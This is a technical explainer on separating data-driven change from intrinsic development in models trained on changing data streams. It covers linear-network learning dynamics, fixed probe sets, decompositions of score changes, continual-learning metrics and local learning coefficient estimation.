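# Telling data-driven change from intrinsic development in models trained on a changing stream

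## How a change in the data can look like a stage of development

A neural network rarely changes at an even pace during training. Little seems to happen for long periods, and then an ability appears or an error rate falls within a small part of the run. Researchers call a period with its own pattern of change a stage, and they study stages to learn how networks acquire their abilities. If the training data also change during the run, a stage may reflect only that change. Telling data-driven change from intrinsic development means working out whether a particular change in a model came from a shift in the data or from the network's own development.

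A network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. A large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For a language model, the loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the word that came next. The program then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little in that direction. This method is called gradient descent, and the learning rate sets the size of the move. The schedule is the plan for the learning rate, batch size and other training settings over the run. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Later measurements depend on these checkpoints because the weights in between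 are not kept.

The stream is the training data in the order the model receives it. If every batch is drawn at random from one pool, the distribution of the data stays constant even though the batches differ. Adding material to the pool changes the distribution, and sorting an unchanged pool can change it too. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, sorted a large text collection by how common its words are, which put more programming material early in the run, more medical abstracts in the middle, and more general web text late. Random order kept the mixture of sources roughly constant.

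### Where streams change today

Developers of large language models now change the data on purpose during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models whose basic training has three parts. Pretraining runs for up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens, which the team selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in this data. A long-context extension then adds 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger one, including many long documents. Midtraining is less than 2% as long as pretraining, so anything the model learns there looks like a sudden jump on a chart of the whole run.

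Other developers divide training into more stages. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports two stages of general pretraining followed by three in which the maximum input length grows from 16,000 to 64,000 to 256,000 tokens. Over those three stages, the share of knowledge data rises from 10.50% to 14.23%, and the share of agentic data (records of multi-step tasks and tool use) rises from 1.50% to 3.30%. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) found that extending the input length in several steps is the dominant practice.

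Such changes of mixture can affect a model's behaviour. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that also completes code inside programming editors. Long reasoning traces made up most of the longest documents in its data and skewed the model toward reasoning-style outputs, so the developers reduced the number of traces. Someone who had only the checkpoints might have taken that drift for a stage in which the model learned to reason at length. But a new mixture may not have a visible effect at all. Most of the mixtures that the Mellum2 team tried gave very similar benchmark scores.

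Streams can also continue after a model's release, though this is still uncommon for the best-known models. Developers of frontier models train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it, then update it in separate rounds, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains. A chatbot that remembers a user's name looks it up in stored text, and its weights don't change. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes such memory as widely used and lasting changes to the weights after deployment as a subject of research. The successive versions of a model still form a slower stream. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat them as a stream in *Continual Learning in Transition* because each round of training can erode what earlier rounds established.

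Some narrower products already update their weights continually. The software company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor made this public in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Shopify retrains all the weights of one of its agents every day on old and new conversations together. Factories have data streams too. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied maintenance models at Bosch, where 25 product configurations over five years kept changing the data the models had to learn from, and where keeping all the old sensor data is often infeasible.

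### Four sources of an observed change

A sudden jump in a metric computed at successive checkpoints may be a *measurement change*, meaning that the metric changed because the data used to compute it changed, while the weights stayed the same. Such a jump is easy to mistake for development when the training log records the loss on the current batch. If harder text enters the stream, the logged loss rises at that step, before the model has updated on any of the new text.

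If the model itself did change, the change has three possible sources. *Data-driven change* would not have happened if the data distribution had stayed the same. *Schedule-driven change* comes from altering the learning rate, the batch size or another training setting. *Intrinsic development* would have happened even if both the data distribution and the schedule had stayed the same.

A change can have several causes at once, and the way developers organise training makes this likely. *ZGCM-1* describes boundaries where the input length (a training setting) and the data mixture change together. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the team ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the resulting models, so a jump across that boundary might come from the new data or from the merging.

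Every weight update comes from data, so nothing a network learns is independent of its data. "Intrinsic" therefore has meaning only relative to a stated counterfactual stream, which is the data the model would have received if nobody had changed anything. Anyone who calls a change intrinsic has to specify which distribution would have continued, from which step, and for how long.

Suppose Olmo 3 gets better at algebra during its 100 billion tokens of midtraining. If another 100 billion tokens of the pretraining mixture would have brought the same gain, the gain is intrinsic relative to that mixture. If it would have taken a trillion tokens of that mixture, the gain is data-driven over a horizon of 100 billion tokens, but over a trillion, the new data only made it come sooner. The answer can also depend on what happens to the learning rate. Many training runs lower it gradually, so "the schedule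 stayed as it was" could mean that the planned decline continues or that the rate stays at its current value.

### Stages without any change in the data

A network can change abruptly even when its data does not. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) demonstrates this with a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has two layers of weights, and each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The network can represent only linear maps, but its learning is nonlinear because its output depends on the product of the two matrices.

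The relation between inputs and outputs in the training data splits into modes. Each mode links one pattern of input features to one pattern of output features, with strength $s$ in the data. In a data set of living things, the distinction between animals and plants might be a strong mode, and the distinction between dogs and cats a weak one.

For a single mode, let $a$ be the weight from the input pattern into the hidden layer and $b$ the weight from there to the output pattern. The network's own strength on this mode is $G = ab$. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, gradient descent with a small learning rate gives

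$$T\,\frac{dG}{dt} = 2G(s - G).$$

Here $t$ counts passes through the data, and the time constant $T$ is one divided by the learning rate. The right-hand side is small when $G$ is close to zero, because each layer's weight grows only in proportion to the other's. It is small again when $G$ gets close to $s$, because little error remains. In between, learning is fast. From a starting strength $G_0$ the solution is

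$$G(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/T}}{e^{2st/T} - 1 + s/G_0},$$

an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at $t = \frac{T}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{G_0} - 1\right)$.

Now suppose the data contain two modes from the beginning, one with $s = 3$ and one with $s = 1$, both starting at $G_0 = 0.001$. The strong mode reaches half its final strength at about $1.33\,T$ and the weak one at about $3.45\,T$. At $2\,T$ the network has learned 98% of the strong mode and 5% of the weak one. An observer would see a rise, a pause and another rise, and could reasonably describe two stages, even though the data never changed.

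The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that keep the modes from interfering with each other. In Saxe and colleagues' simulations from small random weights, the formula still approximated the curves well. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer behaved similarly on the same task, but they expected this to depend on the problem. Later work supports the general picture. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows sharp changes in a six-layer linear network that correspond to increases in the rank of the learned map, roughly the number of independent patterns in it. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer linear network on a fixed set of objects and their features. The network separated animals from plants first, then mammals from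 birds, then dogs from cats. Small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, also pass through stages on a fixed distribution of text.

### The same picture from a change in the data

A change in the data can produce a similar delay under the same equation. Suppose two modes are equally strong, with $s = 3$, but the second is missing from the data at first, so that its inputs occur but have no consistent relation to its outputs. For this mode $s$ is then zero, the equation becomes $T\,dG/dt = -2G^2$, and a strength of 0.001 hardly changes. At $2.12\,T$ the missing relation enters the data. The second mode then needs about $1.33\,T$ to reach half its final strength, as the first one did, and gets there at about $3.45\,T$, the same time as the weak mode on constant data.

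The table gives the strength of each mode as a percentage of its final value.

| Time | Weak mode ($s=1$), constant data | Strong mode ($s=3$), enters at $2.12\,T$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1\,T$ | 1% | 0% |
| $2\,T$ | 5% | 0% |
| $3\,T$ | 29% | 6% |
| $3.45\,T$ | 50% | 49% |
| $4\,T$ | 75% | 96% |
| $5\,T$ | 96% | 100% |

With checkpoints this close together, the curves differ visibly. If the training program saves a checkpoint only every $1.73\,T$, the weak mode on constant data is at about 3%, 50% and 97% of its final strength in successive checkpoints, and the late strong mode is at about 0%, 50% and 100%. A few percentage points of noise can hide that difference. Expressing strength as a share of its final value also hides that one mode ends at 1 and the other at 3. Many tests of real models have the same defect, because a score capped at 100% does not show how strong the underlying pattern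 was in the data.

Denser checkpoints would also make it possible to measure how steeply the share learned rises. At the halfway point, it grows at a rate of $s/(2T)$, which is $0.5/T$ for the weak mode and $1.5/T$ for the strong one. An observer who knew that the mode had $s = 1$ at the start would notice that a slope of $1.5/T$ is three times what constant data would produce.

Without that knowledge, the slope is weak evidence that the data changed. Tripling the learning rate also makes the weak mode's rise three times as steep, so a steep curve may come from the learning-rate schedule. Constant data can even reproduce the late mode's whole curve, if a mode with $s = 3$ is in the data throughout but has a much smaller starting strength, about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. With the starting value tuned exactly, the two curves coincide from $2.12\,T$ onward and differ by less than 0.04 percentage points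 before then. It would be odd for only one mode in this small network to start so weak, but nobody knows the corresponding numbers for an ability of a large language model.

### Why a single run does not identify the cause

Within one training run, the training step and the position in the stream advance together. The model always sees the 40,000th batch at step 40,000. No two checkpoints from the run have had the same amount of training on different data, so any measurement plotted against the step could equally be plotted against the position in the stream. Without outside assumptions, no statistical method can separate the effects of two variables that always change together.

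Timing alone is an unreliable guide to whether a new data mixture caused a change. In the linear network, the late mode is only half learned $1.33\,T$ after its data arrive, and for much of that time hardly anything is visible, so a data-driven change can come long after its cause. The weak mode, trained on constant data, climbs from 29% to 75% between $3\,T$ and $4\,T$. If someone had changed an unrelated part of the data at $3\,T$, that change would have seemed to cause the climb. A run with several data boundaries and several transitions will probably contain a few such coincidences. Repeating the run from different random weights does not remove them if every repetition uses the same stream.

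The causes can also interact, in which case the change can't be cleanly divided between them. Lee and colleagues found that giving the example "dog" extra weight helps their network with "sparrow" while it is learning to tell animals from plants, but hurts its performance on "sparrow" later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds. The effect of new data on a model therefore depends on how far the model has developed when the data arrive.

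Researchers can check one of the four sources with a single run if its checkpoints were saved. They recompute the number for every checkpoint on the same data, and if a jump disappears, it came from a change in measurement. To separate the other three, they need either an exact theory, which exists for the linear network but not for language models, or another run in which the model sees different data at the same training step. This run can use the same data in another order, or it can be a branch, which starts from the same checkpoint with one condition changed. A branch can continue on the old data only if that data was kept. Olmo 3's data and all its intermediate checkpoints are public, but a factory that could not store its sensor readings can no longer make this comparison.

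## Measuring every checkpoint on the same fixed data

To rule out measurement change, researchers rescore the saved checkpoints on the same data. They set aside several probe sets, which are fixed collections of examples used only for measurement, and choose them separately from the stream. They also freeze everything else that affects the score: the wording of the prompts, the sampling settings and, if another model grades the answers, that model's version and instructions. Then they score every checkpoint on every probe set, including sets from parts of the stream that the checkpoint had not yet reached.

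The results form a table with one row per checkpoint and one column per probe set. Differences within a column, beyond noise, come from the weights because the data are fixed, while differences within a row come from the probe sets because the weights are fixed. If the probe sets come from successive parts of the stream, the diagonal holds each checkpoint's score on the data it was receiving at the time. This diagonal is the usual curve of performance on incoming data, and both the weights and the data change from one point to the next.

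Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, built such tables for school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts. Each row is a model trained on everything up to a given date, but the table is read the same way. They split each period's data once, 70% for training and 30% for testing, and used that split for every model. For periods after a model's cutoff, they tested on all the data, since the model had seen none of it. This gives larger samples, but the examples within a column then differ between earlier and later models. Using the same 30% throughout is safer for attributing small differences to the weights.

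### Splitting a change into weights and measurement

Let $M(w,q)$ be the score of weights $w$ on probe set $q$. Suppose the curve on incoming data moves from $M(w_0,q_0)$ to $M(w_1,q_1)$. Adding and subtracting $M(w_1,q_0)$ splits the change in two:

$$M(w_1,q_1)-M(w_0,q_0)=\underbrace{[M(w_1,q_0)-M(w_0,q_0)]}_{\text{weights}}+\underbrace{[M(w_1,q_1)-M(w_1,q_0)]}_{\text{measurement}}.$$

This changes the weights first and the data second. The reverse order is equally valid:

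$$M(w_1,q_1)-M(w_0,q_0)=\underbrace{[M(w_0,q_1)-M(w_0,q_0)]}_{\text{measurement}}+\underbrace{[M(w_1,q_1)-M(w_0,q_1)]}_{\text{weights}}.$$

Take these invented losses, where lower is better:

| | Old data, $q_0$ | New data, $q_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint, $w_0$ | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Later checkpoint, $w_1$ | 2.10 | 2.20 |

The curve on incoming data rises from 2.00 to 2.20. In the first order, the weights contribute +0.10 and the measurement +0.10. In the reverse order, the measurement contributes +0.60 and the weights −0.40. Averaging the two orders gives −0.15 for the weights and +0.35 for the measurement, so on average the model improved, but the curve still rose because the incoming data became harder.

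The average hides the opposite signs of the two weight terms. Statisticians know this problem from the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which uses the same algebra to explain why an outcome differs between two groups. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) applied it to the difference in death rates between men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one data set. With linear regression, at least one component changed sign between the two orders in 27 subsets. With a transformer built for tabular data, this happened in 76 subsets, although only 19 of those reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. They recommend always reporting both orders.

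Quintero and colleagues see no general reason to prefer one order for their hospital data, but with checkpoints each order has a plain meaning. The +0.10 means the model got slightly worse on the old data, and the −0.40 means it got much better on the new data. The first number measures forgetting and the second measures learning, while their average of −0.15 measures neither one separately.

*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (Naszodi, 2021) recommends a third term for the joint effect, so that it isn't counted as part of either factor's effect. In the example, this interaction is $2.20-2.10-2.60+2.00=-0.50$, while the weights contribute +0.10 and the measurement +0.60. If training had changed the loss by the same amount on both probe sets, the interaction would be zero and the two orders would give the same result. A large interaction means that the change in the weights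 affected the loss much more on one kind of data than on the other.

If $w_0$ is the last checkpoint before the new data arrive, a step-by-step training log would show the +0.60 as a jump in loss from 2.00 to 2.60 at the boundary. The loss would then fall to 2.20 as the model learned. Someone with only the two endpoints would see a rise of 0.20 and miss both the jump and the fall.

### A staged curriculum

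The same reversal occurs in a real training run. Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025), in *CurLL*, generated 23.4 billion tokens of synthetic text based on what children learn up to about the age of ten. They divided it into five stages, numbered 0 to 4, and trained a language model with 135 million parameters on the stages in order. After each stage they tested it on held-out questions from all five, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the average grades for responses to instructions:

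| Trained through | Stage 0 test | Stage 1 test | Stage 2 test | Stage 3 test | Stage 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 | 4.16 | 3.29 | 2.97 | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Stage 1 | 3.94 | 3.87 | 3.38 | 3.26 | 2.98 |
| Stage 2 | 3.99 | 3.75 | 3.72 | 3.47 | 3.19 |
| Stage 3 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 3.61 | 3.82 | 3.34 |
| Stage 4 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.62 | 3.78 |

On the fixed stage 4 test, the model's grade rose with every stage of training, from 2.49 to 3.78. On the fixed stage 0 test, it fell from 4.16 to 3.73, with about half of the drop after the first change of stage and about half after the last. If we tested the model only on the stage it had just finished, we would get the grades on the diagonal (4.16, 3.87, 3.72, 3.82, 3.78), and the model would instead seem to get worse for two stages and then level off.

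The grade drops by 0.38 between the first and last points of the diagonal. Comparing the weights on the stage 0 test gives a contribution of −0.43 from the weights and +0.05 from the measurement. Comparing them on the stage 4 test gives +1.29 from the weights and −1.67 from the measurement. Both components change sign between the two calculations, and averaging each one (+0.43 for the weights and −0.81 for the measurement) would completely hide the forgetting.

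The grading model partly took the stage into account when marking, so a 3.8 on the stage 0 test and a 3.8 on the stage 4 test may not reflect the same standard. The measurement terms therefore mix the effects of harder questions and different marking. Comparisons down a column don't have this problem. But Kalyan and colleagues used a single random seed, so a difference as small as the one between 3.94 and 3.99 may be noise.

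### Why accuracy on incoming data misleads

In online continual learning, a model trains on examples as they arrive. The standard score has been online accuracy, which measures how well the model predicts the labels of each incoming batch before it trains on them. Although the model has never seen these examples, it can score far above chance without using the images, by repeating recent labels. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* with a "blind" classifier, which ignores the images and predicts the most common label among the last few examples. On a stream of photographs of 10,788 landmarks, repeating the previous label was right 50% of the time, against 0.01% for random guessing. On a stream of 39 million photographs in time order, labelled by place, using the last ten labels gave 17%, against 2% for guessing.

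The blind classifier succeeds because neighbouring examples in these streams often share a label. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) also describes how a model can fit the labels without using the images when images of one category arrive in bursts. If a stream became burstier halfway through, online accuracy would rise even for a classifier with no weights to change, and the rise could be mistaken for a new stage of development.

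Neural networks can exploit the same pattern. Hammoud and colleagues trained only the last layer of one, using only the most recent examples. It reached 82% online accuracy on the landmarks but 5% on test images from the whole stream. On the location data it reached 27% and 1%. They proposed measuring near-future accuracy, which skips ahead by $S$ examples before testing. They set $S$ to the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which was 256 examples for the landmarks and 16,384 for the locations. On the landmarks, networks trained only on recent examples scored about 70 percentage points lower on near-future accuracy than on online accuracy, while networks trained on random samples of all past data scored about the same on both.

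Other researchers adopted the idea, and the survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) lists near-future accuracy among the metrics for online learning. This metric corrects for neighbouring labels, but its test examples still change as the stream moves on, so it cannot replace a fixed probe set.

Newer work often reports several scores. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) gives online accuracy alongside accuracy on all the classes seen so far, measured every 50 batches. The second score is closer to a fixed probe, but the set of classes grows, so the average can fall when a new class is added even if no weight has changed. Reporting a separate score for each test set avoids this problem. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) also add a test set with each new task, but they can track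 the score on the first task by itself. They measure it as often as every update, which catches brief drops after a task boundary that sparse checkpoints miss.

### When some columns are harder than others

Even a finished model's score depends on the date of the test data. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, on questions sorted by year. Both versions did better on more recent years when answering questions about news articles, but worse when predicting which papers a scientific article cites. These differences are measurement change, but a chart of either series could be mistaken for evidence that a model was learning or forgetting.

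Text from some years is harder to predict than text from others, so researchers need to allow for this when comparing columns. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of web text. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year $t$ of the model trained on year $s$, they report the excess loss $L(s,t)-L(t,t)$. This removes the difficulty of the test year and leaves the loss added by training on a different year. The excess loss grew steadily with the distance between the years, and it was greater for models tested on later text than for models tested on earlier text.

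*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar correction to a single model that keeps training. The benchmark has 114 web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024, roughly one a month, with held-out pages from each. A model trains first on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl and then on the other crawls in order. Its regret on a month's pages is its loss minus the loss, on the same pages, of a reference model trained on all the months together. The subtraction shifts every loss in a column by the same amount, so it leaves the differences between checkpoints in that column unchanged, but it makes the rows and the diagonal easier to interpret.

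Their results also show that the diagonal can miss forgetting. One comparison used models with 3 billion parameters trained on 440 billion tokens. The simplest method restarted the learning rate every month and reused no old data. Its average regret was −0.011 on the current month, tied for best, and 0.082 on earlier months, tied for worst. Another method devoted half of each month's training to older data and lowered the peak learning rate over time. Its average regret was 0.016 on the current month and −0.002 on earlier months. A developer who looked only at current data would pick the first method.

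### Choosing the probe sets

To study a change in the data mixture, researchers need at least one held-out set from before the change and one from after it. A third set, from a corpus that neither mixture favours, helps to show whether a change in the model is general, but it is a poor substitute for the other two. Li and colleagues also tested their final models on 22 standard tasks that don't depend on dates. At 440 billion tokens, all their continual methods had average scores between 48.8 and 50.1, although they differed widely in how much old web text they had forgotten.

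Synthetic tests can isolate one ability and control its difficulty. Each CurLL question belongs to one of more than 1,300 narrowly defined skills, so a researcher can see which skills account for a decline. But synthetic questions may resemble synthetic training text in style, and a model can learn that style too. Researchers can reuse whichever sets they choose for measurements other than loss and accuracy, such as the data-refined local learning coefficient, which measures a model's complexity on chosen data.

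**Sample size.** Scoring both checkpoints on the same questions reduces noise, because many answers don't change. Let $a$ be the share of questions that go from wrong to right and $f$ the share that go from right to wrong. The accuracy changes by $a-f$, and with $n$ independent questions its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a+f-(a-f)^2}{n}}.$$

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models on web text from after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its original training data ended, and tested them on questions from daily news. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, Llama-3.1-8B went from wrong to right on 8.2% of the questions and from right to wrong on 8.5%. Its accuracy therefore fell by only 0.3 percentage points, although about one in six of its answers changed.

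With 1,000 such questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy between two checkpoints would be 1.3 percentage points. It would be 2.2 points if each checkpoint had a separate set of 1,000 questions and accuracy were near 50%. Even with the same set for both checkpoints, a researcher would need about 26,000 questions to measure a change to within half a point at 95% confidence. These figures cover only the noise from choosing the questions. Retraining can also change scores. When Öncel and colleagues retrained two of the models, their scores moved by up to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

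If probe questions or close copies of them leak into the stream, the score jumps at that point, and the jump looks just like a new stage. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because other articles may cover the same event. In Öncel and colleagues' study, about 1% of the news questions came from articles in the main training set. To see whether memorised pages explained the gains, they wrote more questions from articles known to be in the training text, and the gains were similar. They also wrote questions from pages published after the last training crawl, and five of the six models still improved.

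Old material can also return to the stream under a new date. In the crawls that Öncel and colleagues used, only 30–40% of the web addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl. Five of the six models got better on questions about events before their cutoff, and the researchers attribute this mainly to the old pages. A model may therefore still be training on the material covered by a probe set labelled "old".

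A model that answers 98% of the questions correctly has almost no room to show improvement. Loss is often more informative because it can start falling while accuracy is still at chance and keep falling after accuracy has reached its ceiling. Li and colleagues tried accuracy-based versions of their time-stamped tests but had trouble getting a meaningful signal above the noise, so they relied on perplexity, which is computed from the loss.

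A fixed set also becomes less representative of the data the model receives in use. On a benchmark of programming problems, Thomas and colleagues used one month's score to predict a later month's. The error more than doubled when the score was twelve months old instead of one. An old set is still valid for comparing two checkpoints, because both are tested on the same questions. Adding a new set and scoring the earlier checkpoints on it as well is better than replacing an old one.

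### Why the weights changed

A change down a column shows that the weights changed in a way that affects the model's results on those examples. The cause could still be the new data, the schedule, or development that would have happened anyway.

Even a drop on old data does not prove that the distribution shifted. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) split a 100-class image dataset into ten chunks and trained a network on one chunk at a time. Accuracy was 63.4% when the chunks had the same distribution and 53.0% when each chunk brought new classes, compared with 73.7% for ordinary training on all the data together. About half of the loss seen with new classes therefore occurred even without a shift in the distribution.

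In another experiment with 50 identically distributed chunks, the network reached 100% accuracy on each chunk's training images. When training moved to the next chunk, accuracy on those images quickly fell to about the level of the test set, while test accuracy improved over the run. A probe set of old training examples would therefore have shown a collapse even as the network improved on held-out data from the same distribution, which is a strong reason to keep probe examples out of training.

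The learning-rate schedule can also change scores on the same fixed data. Li and colleagues found that, with the training data unchanged, a lower peak learning rate improved results on earlier months and worsened them on the current month. If a developer raises the learning rate when a new mixture arrives, either change could cause a drop in scores on old data.

Gains are just as ambiguous, because the models that improved on old news questions had received re-crawled pages but had also trained for longer, and more of the original mixture might have helped as much. Researchers need a second run to choose between such explanations. Kalyan and colleagues made one by training another model on the same five stages shuffled together. It scored 4.16 on the stage 0 test and 3.46 on the stage 4 test, while the model trained in order scored 3.73 and 3.78 at the end of training. Both models had the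 same data and training settings, so any difference that isn't due to chance comes from the order of the data.

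## Computing learning coefficients for chosen weights and chosen data

Loss and accuracy on a fixed probe set show how well a model does on that data, but not which parts of the network are responsible. The local learning coefficient (LLC) provides some of that information. It measures how tightly a set of data constrains a model's weights, and researchers can compute it for the whole network or one component, on any probe set. If they compute it on the data the model is currently receiving, it can jump when the data change, just as the loss can.

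### How volume defines the coefficient

Many settings of a network's weights produce nearly the same outputs. Some small changes to the weights raise the loss at once, and others make no difference. Take a checkpoint $w^*$ at a local minimum, where no nearby weights have a lower loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks toward zero, this volume shrinks like

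$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant factor, and $m$ is a whole number. If $m$ is 1, the logarithm drops out. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the LLC as a local version of a quantity from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of models in which different weights can give the same outputs.

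Suppose a model has one weight and its loss is $w^2$. The weights with a loss below $\epsilon$ lie between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes 0, because its interval doesn't shrink as $\epsilon$ does. When the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a different weight, the contributions add, so $w_1^2+w_2^4+w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1. A network with $d$ weights has an LLC of at most $d/2$, which it reaches if the loss rises quadratically in every direction.

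The LLC, $\lambda$, is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify weights near the minimum each time the permitted excess loss is halved, which is why researchers describe it as a measure of complexity. It does not measure steepness. For example, a loss of $100w^2$ has the same LLC as $w^2$, because the factor of 100 only changes $c$.

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect stages in the LLC even when the data distribution is constant. According to the theory, Bayesian learning favors the solution with the lowest value of approximately $n\ell+\lambda\log n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\ell$ is the solution's loss and $\lambda$ is its LLC. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 5 higher. Bayesian learning favors the solution with the lower LLC until $n$ reaches roughly 4,200, and then favors the one with the lower loss,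 so more examples from the same distribution are enough to cause the switch. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to gradient descent on small batches.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near the checkpoint and measure how much higher their loss is on average:

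$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left[\mathbb{E}\,\ell_n(w)-\ell_n(w^*)\right].$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over weights drawn with a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

which favours weights that have a low loss and lie close to the checkpoint. The number $\beta$ is an inverse temperature: the higher it is, the more strongly the sampling favours low loss. The number $\gamma$ is the localisation strength.

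The one-weight example shows why this works. If the loss is $w^2$ and $\gamma$ is negligible, the sampled weights follow a bell curve with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. Their average loss is also $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. If the loss is $100w^2$, the variance is a hundred times smaller, so the average loss is the same and the result is again 1/2.

To draw the samples, researchers use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary small-batch training with added noise and a pull back toward the starting point. The procedure for one checkpoint is:

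1. Start a copy of the model at $w^*$.
2. Draw a small batch $B$ of probe data, compute its loss and gradient, and record the loss.
3. Change the weights by
$$\Delta w=\frac{\eta}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla\ell_B(w)+\gamma(w^*-w)\Big]+\text{noise},$$
where $\eta$ is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\eta$ for each weight.
4. Repeat for a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and discard the early losses if they are still climbing.
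5. Run several such chains, average the recorded losses, subtract the checkpoint's own loss and multiply by $n\beta$.

The update depends on $n$ and $\beta$ only through their product. Lau and colleagues set $\beta=1/\log n$. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that this choice forces very small steps when $n$ is large. It replaced $n$ with the batch size, 100 for its language model, which gives $n\beta=100/\log 100\approx 21.7$.

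The step size needs the most care. Steps that are too small keep the chain too close to the checkpoint, which makes the estimate too low. Steps that are too large cause numerical errors that push the estimate up or make it diverge. Lau and colleagues recommend a step size at which a related sampling method, which rejects steps with large numerical errors, would accept 90–95% of steps on average. If the acceptance rate is lower, the steps should be smaller.

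With too small a $\gamma$, the chain can leave for a different and better minimum. With too large a $\gamma$, the pull toward the checkpoint drowns out the loss. For a single weight with loss $aw^2$, the effect has an exact form:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\cdot\frac{2n\beta a}{2n\beta a+\gamma}.$$

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a general version that sums over all directions. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, values from published work on a small transformer, a loss of $w^2$ yields an estimate of 0.12 and a loss of $100w^2$ yields 0.48. The true LLC is 1/2 in both cases, so in practice the estimate depends on the steepness of the loss even though the LLC does not.

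Each sample takes about as much compute as one training step. For a language model with 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues took about 200 hours on one GPU to estimate the LLC at every checkpoint. For further training runs, they used fewer chains and needed about 2 hours per run on Google TPUs.

### Choosing the weights and the data

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, defined versions of the LLC for parts of a network and for other data. To compute the *weight-refined LLC*, they vary only one component's weights and hold the rest at their checkpoint values. To compute the *data-refined LLC*, they vary all the weights but measure the loss on a chosen probe distribution $q'$ instead of the training distribution.

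The weights and the data can be chosen together. If $V$ is the set of weights that may vary, $\lambda(w^*;V,q')$ describes how tightly the data $q'$ constrain those weights when the rest of the network is held fixed. To estimate it, the sampler updates only the weights in $V$ and draws every batch from $q'$, both for the gradients and for the average loss.

The coefficients of components do not generally add up to the coefficient of the whole. The sum can be too large. For the loss $(w_1+w_2)^2$ at the origin, each weight alone has an LLC of 1/2, but the two together also have an LLC of 1/2, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The sum can also be too small. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ at the origin, each weight alone has an LLC of 0, but the two together have an LLC of 1/2.

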